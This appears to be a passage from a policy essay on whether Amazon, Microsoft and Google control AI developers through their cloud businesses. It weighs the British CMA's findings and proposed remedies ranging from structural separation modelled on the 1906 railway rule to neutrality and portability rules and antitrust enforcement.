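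Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, which weakens Nvidia's position, and Anthropic uses chips from both companies. But a developer can rent these chips only from the company that designed them or its partners. The Open Markets Institute argues that a developer who commits to one becomes "beholden to a single supplier". Competition with Nvidia may therefore strengthen the cloud companies. Evans writes that Anthropic has reportedly talked to Samsung about making a chip of its own, which could eventually free it from both Nvidia and the cloud companies.

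Electricity and planning permission are harder to buy. Texas accounts for more than a quarter of the data centre capacity that companies plan to build in the United States by 2030. According to Stratechery's *2026.46* (2026), Governor Greg Abbott declared a moratorium on new data centre permits in September 2026, and Gina Hinojosa, who defeated him in November, has promised to halt construction. A contract for compute is of little use until the building has power, and Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* advises investors to watch the difference between contracted capacity and capacity that has power.

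Such limits restrict Amazon and Microsoft as well as their customers, so the cloud companies do not control every stage of production. However, a ban on new data centres also makes existing ones more valuable. The three big cloud companies already have many, while a newcomer with money and chips would have nowhere to install them.

Stoller himself called cloud computing a capital story in 2024, and the CMA largely agrees. It found that new entrants must spend heavily on data centres and equipment, that they could not recover much of this money if they failed, and that the largest providers have lower average costs. Anthropic's share sale, the largest ever, raised about $81 billion, less than a seventh of what Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet, plan to spend in 2026 alone. If capital is the real chokepoint, these three companies control much of it, although Alphabet's need to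 sell stock and borrow shows that they too depend on investors.

### What the British regulator found

The CMA reviewed the main AI partnerships under British merger law, which covers deals that give one company "material influence" over another, even without a majority stake. It decided in September 2024 that Amazon's deal with Anthropic was outside its powers, mainly because Anthropic's British sales were too small. In November 2024 it found that Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic.

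The CMA's March 2025 decision on Microsoft and OpenAI was less favorable to the cloud companies. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had had a high level of material influence over OpenAI's commercial policy since 2019. But it found that this influence had not become control, so there was no new merger to investigate. This supports Stoller's point that a company can gain influence without a formal acquisition. None of the three decisions settled whether the partnerships harmed competition.

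The CMA was much more critical of the cloud market itself. In July 2025, it found that AWS and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of the market for rented infrastructure in Britain and the European Economic Area, while Google had 5% to 10%. Both leaders had earned returns well above their cost of capital for years. The CMA blamed high barriers to entry, egress fees, technical obstacles to switching, and Microsoft's practice of charging rival clouds more for its software. As an illustration, it calculated that prices 5% above the competitive level would cost British customers about £500 million a year.

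The CMA found that Microsoft, AWS and Google were much stronger in AI than other cloud providers, partly because of their partnerships with developers. But it judged that AI had not yet materially changed competition in the cloud market. It also thought that contracts committing customers to a minimum spend did not harm competition in their current form, because other providers could profitably compete against them. The CMA examined how AI affected competition between cloud providers, whereas Stoller's argument is about how those providers affect competition in AI. Its findings therefore support his view of the cloud market more than his view of who controls AI.

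The inquiry recommended investigating whether AWS and Microsoft had "strategic market status", which would let the regulator impose binding rules on their cloud businesses. In *Actions on cloud and business software* (March 2026), the CMA's board instead accepted voluntary steps by the two companies. They agreed to drop egress fees for British customers who switch providers, reduce the fees for customers who use several clouds, and connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's.

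The law firm Steptoe welcomed this as a turn towards deal-making. The Balanced Economy Project's *Cloud giants are found to be harming UK competition* had criticised the CMA in 2025 for delaying enforcement. The CMA is still examining cloud services. It said in October 2026 that AWS and Microsoft could do more to improve choice, and in November it asked for evidence on tools that developers use to manage logins and run software across clouds, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026). It has also proposed strategic market status for Microsoft's business software, which would let it address the licensing complaint.

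### Fierce competition among AI developers

Stoller's account of the AI market in September 2026 seems to support the case that cloud providers do not control AI. He wrote that developers compete fiercely with each other and with cheaper Chinese models, and recent prices support him. OpenAI decided to cut the price of one GPT-5.6 model by 80% and another by 20%, while Anthropic dropped plans to charge more for Sonnet 5. Liu (2026), in *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*, attributes this to Chinese competition. The technology analyst Ben Thompson (2026), in *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, expects the leading American developers to be fine.

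A supplier can be powerful even when its customers compete fiercely. If ten bakeries buy flour from three mills and keep undercutting each other, bread is cheap and each bakery has little left after paying for flour. The mills can still do well, provided they do not undercut each other too. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 11% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz, and AWS's margin was 37% in 2024. We would expect a gap like this if the cloud companies were the mills, though the comparison is loose because Anthropic spends so much on developing future models.

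Chinese models fit the argument less well. Chinese developers can train on clouds in their own country, and many publish their models' weights, so Amazon cannot stop such a model from reaching the market. Amazon can still earn money from these models, as it does by offering Moonshot AI's on Bedrock.

Stoller's two claims are therefore compatible if "control" means that the cloud companies get paid whichever developer wins and can demand good terms from most developers. The claims are harder to reconcile if "control" means deciding who may compete, which is part of how he defines monopoly. The clearest evidence of control in this second sense would be a cloud provider withholding compute from a developer because their models competed. FTC staff warned that this could happen but did not find that it had.

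## The proposed remedies, from separation to enforcing existing law

### What Stoller and AELP have asked for

In mid-2020, when AI was a small part of the cloud business, Stoller, Garofalo and Webb proposed breaking up Amazon in *Understanding Amazon*, an AELP report. They wanted to divide the company into separate business lines and then set rules for each market, an approach they called "regulated competition". They listed cloud computing among Amazon's divisions, so AWS would presumably have become a separate company. They hoped to end conflicts of interest, weaken Amazon politically and stop it from using cash from AWS and its marketplace to support lines that lost money. Most of their examples came from retail.

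In his January 2024 statement on the AI partnerships, Stoller said that "enforcers need to step in". He did not say whether the cloud companies should sell their stakes, cancel their contracts or do something else.

AELP went further in April 2025, but in general terms. Morgan Harper, its director of policy and advocacy, told a Senate subcommittee that Big Tech companies "need to be broken up" (Harper, 2025, *Written Testimony of Morgan Harper*). Harper also complained that Google, after struggling to sell an AI product separately, bundled it with its office software and raised the price. Breaking up a company might not affect its cloud business at all. If Google sold its advertising business, for example, it could still own both Gemini and the data centres that Gemini's competitors rent.

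Other organisations have set out what separation would mean for the cloud. The FTC's *Tech Summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a collection of quotations, has a section on structural separation as a way to help competition in chips and cloud services. The Open Markets Institute published its proposals in May 2025. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) followed in September with a blueprint for federal legislation, including a sample bill.

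### The railway rule of 1906

Structural separation bars the owner of one stage of production from owning or competing in another stage that depends on it. American railways are the classic example. Some owned coal mines, and independent mines nearby often had no other way to get their coal to market. A railway could sell more of its own coal by charging those mines more or leaving them short of wagons when demand was high.

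Congress first tried a non-discrimination rule, a duty to serve all customers, including rivals, on the same terms. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 required "reasonable and just" rates and prohibited discriminatory practices. But a railway that owns a mine can still have an advantage over rival mines when it charges them all the same rate. Suppose it costs the railway $1 to carry a ton of coal, and it charges every mine $2. Its own mine's $2 goes to the parent company, so the combined company's real cost is only $1, while an independent mine's is $2.

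The Hepburn Act of 1906 dealt with the ownership itself by barring railways from carrying most goods they had produced. A railway that no longer sold coal had nothing to gain from harming an independent mine.

In 1909 the Supreme Court decided that the rule still allowed a railway to carry coal from a mining company in which it held shares, as long as the two companies were genuinely separate. This left a gap, because railways could keep a financial interest in the coal they carried. A law that barred Amazon from making AI models but let it keep its shares in Anthropic would leave a similar gap.

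Campaigners use "separation" to mean several different rules. AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* lists options including divestment of the cloud business and a ban on cloud companies entering the AI model market. The table compares these two with a ban on holding stakes in AI developers.

| Rule | Amazon would sell | Microsoft would sell | Google would sell | Part of Stoller's case it addresses |
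|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spin off the cloud business | AWS | Azure | Google Cloud | One company has power over many trades |
| No cloud provider may make AI models | Its own models, or AWS | Its own models, or Azure | Gemini, or Google Cloud | Developers rent compute from a competitor |
| No cloud provider may hold stakes in AI developers | Its Anthropic shares | Its OpenAI and Anthropic shares | Its Anthropic shares | Big Tech gains influence without a formal acquisition |

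### Spinning off the cloud business

Open Markets Institute's *Engineering the Cloud Commons* calls for the dominant technology companies to divest their clouds, which would become independent companies. The institute wants to stop cloud providers from favouring their parents' other services, and to stop the parents from using products such as operating systems to lock customers into their clouds. Britain's CMA objected to Microsoft charging rival clouds more for its software, and Microsoft would have much less reason to do that if it no longer owned Azure. Ramzanali would also ban shared staff and directors, so that a standalone AWS could not pass information to Amazon.

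A spin-off leaves open which company gets the AI models and the shares in AI developers. If AWS took Amazon's AI models and its Anthropic shares with it, Anthropic would still be renting computing power from a company that was both its competitor and its shareholder.

Google would be harder to divide than Amazon because it uses its data centres for search and Gemini as well as for cloud customers. Ramzanali would exempt private clouds, the computing infrastructure a company runs for its own use. Google could therefore keep some data centres for itself and sell the rental business, but someone would have to divide the buildings, chips and power contracts. Ramzanali accepts that the exemption would also let companies such as Meta keep training models in their own data centres.

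A split might make the companies less efficient. A single owner can move chips from search to model training when search is quiet, but two separate companies would need a contract to do that. Andy Jassy, who then ran AWS and now runs Amazon, said in 2019 that AWS would spin off if regulators forced it to, but that he did not see how customers would benefit, according to ITPro's *AWS would spin out from Amazon if "forced" by US regulators*.

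Prince, Sokol and Zhu (2025) argued that many of the remedies proposed in the Google search case needed "significant reconsideration" for the sake of innovation and consumers. A technology industry association funded their paper, and all three authors disclosed recent work for Google. The paper was about search, so we still have no good estimate of what splitting off a cloud business would cost.

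Another objection is that independent clouds would have less money for data centres. Google Cloud, for example, would lose access to the cash from Google's search advertising. At Amazon, the cloud business has often funded the rest of the company. The journalist Baratta writes that profits from AWS subsidised the investments Amazon needed to dominate online retail. An independent AWS could keep its profits, but they might not be enough to pay for its data centres. AWS's operating profit was running at around $70 billion a year in mid-2026, while Amazon planned $220 billion of capital spending, most of it for AI data centres.

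Independent clouds could borrow or sell shares, as Alphabet already does. Lenders would probably charge AWS far less than the 15% or so that CoreWeave's bonds yield, because AWS has large profits and many kinds of customers. Still, lenders might not finance construction at the present pace. Slower construction would be a drawback while compute is scarce, though it would matter less if the industry is building too much.

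Shareholders would not necessarily lose from a breakup. They could receive shares in the new cloud company, or the parent could sell it for cash. Ramzanali cites finance commentators and former executives who thought the separate businesses would be worth more than the combined one, partly because some customers are reluctant to buy from a competitor. Yet none of the three companies has separated voluntarily. Their executives may prefer to run larger companies, or staying together may be more valuable than these commentators and former executives think.

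### Keeping cloud providers out of AI models

Ramzanali's proposal would bar a company from owning businesses in both the basic cloud and the products that depend on it. The basic cloud consists of rented infrastructure and the software platforms on which customers build. The dependent products are AI models, AI applications and finished software that runs on the cloud.

This rule directly addresses the developer's fear of its supplier. A cloud company with no model of its own would gain little from withholding chips from Anthropic or studying its use of compute. It would want as many successful developers as possible because each would be a potential customer.

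Ramzanali's rule covers far more than chatbots. Microsoft sells its Office programs as online software, so it would apparently have to choose between Azure and much of its office software business. A narrower law could apply only to AI models, but Microsoft could then still favour its own AI applications over competing ones from its cloud customers.

The parts of a cloud are harder to tell apart than coal and a railway. Ramzanali says the boundary between infrastructure and platforms is blurry, which is why he keeps them together. In May 2025 Amazon advertised 356 cloud products, Microsoft more than 300 and Google more than 150. For example, AWS could presumably keep its Bedrock service, because Bedrock sells access to other companies' models. But if AWS engineers adapted one of those models for a customer, a regulator would have to decide whether AWS was now making AI models.

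Ramzanali would have an agency decide which product categories to separate, but the duty to separate would apply even if the agency did not act. This would stop the companies from keeping everything while they argued over hundreds of products, though they would still spend years contesting the difficult ones.

Google would also lose some of the benefit of designing its chips, data centres and models together. It could recover part of this by contract, since an independent Gemini company could rent Google Cloud's chips, as Anthropic already does. But the two companies would have to negotiate over things that Google can now decide alone.

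### Selling the stakes in AI developers

Banning cloud companies from holding stakes in AI developers would come closest to addressing Stoller's complaint about "quasi-mergers", because it would remove their shareholder rights and their share of the developers' gains. In a policy roadmap written with Mozilla, the Open Markets Institute recommended blocking anticompetitive partnerships and breaking up existing exclusive agreements, according to its *Open Markets Demands a People’s AI Action Plan*. The AI Now Institute's proposals include a ban on chip designers investing in AI developers. That would apply to Nvidia, and potentially to Amazon and Google, which also design chips.

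At Anthropic's first-day valuation, Google's 14% stake would be worth around $245 billion, or somewhat less after dilution from the new shares. That is about three times what Anthropic raised in its listing. Google would probably need years to sell that much stock without pushing down the price, but it could instead distribute the shares to its own shareholders.

Selling the shares would not cancel Anthropic's contracts, under which it owes the three cloud companies at least $276 billion. According to Critical Takes, Rikap thinks the cloud companies dominate smaller firms "without owning them". If she is right, a ban on ownership would leave much of their power in place. It could also hurt Anthropic in one respect, because Amazon would no longer hold shares that lose value if it overcharges Anthropic for compute.

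Anthropic can now raise money on the stock market, but a new startup cannot. Congress could exempt small investments, which would protect a source of funding for young companies. The exemption would also leave in place the thousands of little-known deals that Kim and Widder found. As a compromise, Congress could allow the investments but forbid investors from requiring startups to spend the money on the investor's cloud.

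### Equal treatment, regulated prices and easier switching

None of these three rules would create a new cloud provider. AWS would still have 26% of the world market immediately after a breakup, and newcomers would still need capital for data centres, which ProMarket calls a barrier to entry. An independent AWS would have less reason to favour one developer over another, but it could still overcharge all of them.

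The Open Markets Institute wants to regulate the cloud as a utility, like electricity. A dedicated regulator would require fair, transparent and non-discriminatory terms and test whether providers could withstand failures. According to The Nation, the plan also includes rate regulation, which would limit prices directly. To set rates, the regulator would have to estimate the cost of chips that lose much of their value within a few years. If it set prices too low, providers might build less and the shortage would get worse.

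The institute also proposes that governments buy less from the big three and fund some "public compute", which could serve researchers and startups. This would give small developers another supplier, but at the prices in Anthropic's contracts, few governments could afford to supply a leading one.

Ramzanali's neutrality rules would require providers to treat "similarly situated" customers alike in access, price and quality. He would also prohibit cloud credits, discounts for committed spending, egress fees, priority for favoured customers when supply is limited, and the use of customers' private data to copy their products. Providers would have to publish their policies on pricing and refusing service.

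These rules would cover contracts that separation would not affect, but they are hard to apply. A startup that spends $50,000 a month is a very different customer from Anthropic, which has promised AWS at least $110 billion, and some of Anthropic's discount may reflect lower costs. A ban on credits would end a practice that can lock startups in to one provider, but it would also take free compute from companies that could not start without it, and the CMA saw no present harm from credits.

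A cloud provider that still owned a model would also have the railway's advantage of paying itself. That advantage shrinks when compute is scarce, because every chip Google uses for Gemini is one it could have rented to somebody else. The advantage would return once there was spare capacity.

Portability rules would let customers move their data to another provider, and interoperability rules would require providers to make their clouds work together. Ramzanali wants providers to transfer data promptly and without charge. He also wants an agency to decide which kinds of product must work across clouds, using open standards where they exist. In his example, a life science company could run its business analysis on Azure, train models on CoreWeave because its chips were cheaper, and deploy them on Google Cloud.

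In 2024 the big three began waiving some exit charges for customers who were leaving their clouds entirely. Hogg and Bulla (2026), in *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive*, argue that this has had little practical effect. They cite a report for the European Commission that put one-time transfer costs at less than 1% of yearly cloud spending. Customers spend far more on adapting their systems, running two clouds during the move and duplicate software licences. Most also want to move only part of their data, and to do it slowly, so they may not qualify for the waiver.

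A rough calculation supports them. At an assumed price of five cents a gigabyte, moving a million gigabytes would cost $50,000, or about 0.4% of the bill for a developer that spends $12 million a year on compute. But if the developer moved that much every week to use two clouds at once, it would pay $2.6 million a year, or more than a fifth of its compute bill. Ramzanali's ban on egress fees would also cover these regular transfers, so it could do more than the waivers.

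Hogg and Bulla, of the Foundation for American Innovation, would rather tackle bundling. Cloud providers run marketplaces for other companies' software and give bigger discounts to customers who buy more there. Like the CMA, Hogg and Bulla object to Microsoft's software licensing. They welcome OpenAI's move beyond Azure and the arrival of specialist clouds, but warn that the big providers could also use exclusive or early access to AI models to keep customers.

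### The prospects in court and in Congress

Two federal judges found Google to be an illegal monopolist, but neither ordered a breakup, as Hendrix notes in *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?* (2026). In the search case, Judge Mehta decided in September 2025 that Google could keep its Chrome browser, giving weight to new competition from AI chatbots.

That reasoning is a problem for Stoller's side, because a judge has less reason to break up the large technology companies if AI threatens them. Ferguson wrote in January 2025 that AI might be the most significant challenge to Big Tech's dominance. Stoller thinks the same companies are gaining influence over their AI challengers, but a court would need evidence of that influence before it ordered a cloud company to sell anything.

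The Justice Department seems unlikely to bring such a case soon. According to the Stoller essay that Belshaw quotes, Attorney General Todd Blanche said in September 2026 that the department would lean strongly against suing AI companies. The FTC, the states and private companies can still sue under antitrust law.

Congress could require separation without waiting for a court. Two bills, the Ending Platform Monopolies Act of 2021 and the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023, would have restricted conflicts of interest at large platforms, but neither became law. Ramzanali thinks both would probably have applied to the three companies' ownership of their clouds, though regulators would have decided platform by platform. Harper says that in 2022 the large technology companies spent more than $90 million on lobbying and $200 million on advertisements to defeat legislation against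 them.

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. The AI policy publication Transformer judged in November 2026 that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although it would still need President Trump's signature. Democrats controlled both houses and the presidency in 2021 and 2022 but did not pass the platform bills.

Delay could make separation harder. Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a crash like those in the railway industry could let dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. A judge or regulator might also be more willing to let Microsoft buy a specialist cloud company that would otherwise go bankrupt.

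### Stoller on enforcing existing law

By September 2026 Stoller had come to doubt the value of any new rules. In the passages that Belshaw reproduces, Stoller argues that an "elite consensus" exempts powerful people and companies from the law. This consensus blocks existing rules, he writes, and would also stop future ones from making AI safe. He would not oppose new rules or agencies but considers them beside the point. He sees more promise in lawsuits by private parties and state officials, along with a broader change in political culture.

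Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) come to nearly the opposite conclusion. They expect regulation in advance to work better than antitrust suits brought after the harm is done. A lawsuit can take too long to save a startup, but Stoller objects that officials who will not sue under existing law may not enforce new rules either.

His argument is stronger against neutrality rules than against separation. To enforce equal treatment, a regulator would have to keep checking prices, discounts and waiting times across hundreds of products, whereas anyone can see who owns AWS. Ramzanali lists ease of administration among the traditional reasons for separation. A later, more lenient government would also find it difficult to undo a completed spin-off.

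Separation still needs officials willing to begin it and judges willing to uphold it. The wording of the railway rule was clear enough, but the Supreme Court allowed the shareholdings anyway. If Stoller is right about the courts, the cloud companies would have a good chance of persuading judges to weaken a separation law in the same way.

Existing law could also achieve part of what advocates of separation want. The Clayton Act of 1914 prohibits buying even part of a company's shares if the purchase may substantially lessen competition. The Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that states and private parties can ask a court to order a sale under that law. A state attorney general could therefore challenge Google's stake in Anthropic without help from Congress or the Justice Department. A ban on Google making its own models would be much harder to win this way, because Google built Gemini instead of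 buying it. Even to challenge the stake, the state would need evidence of likely harm to competition, and FTC staff identified only risks in their 2025 report.
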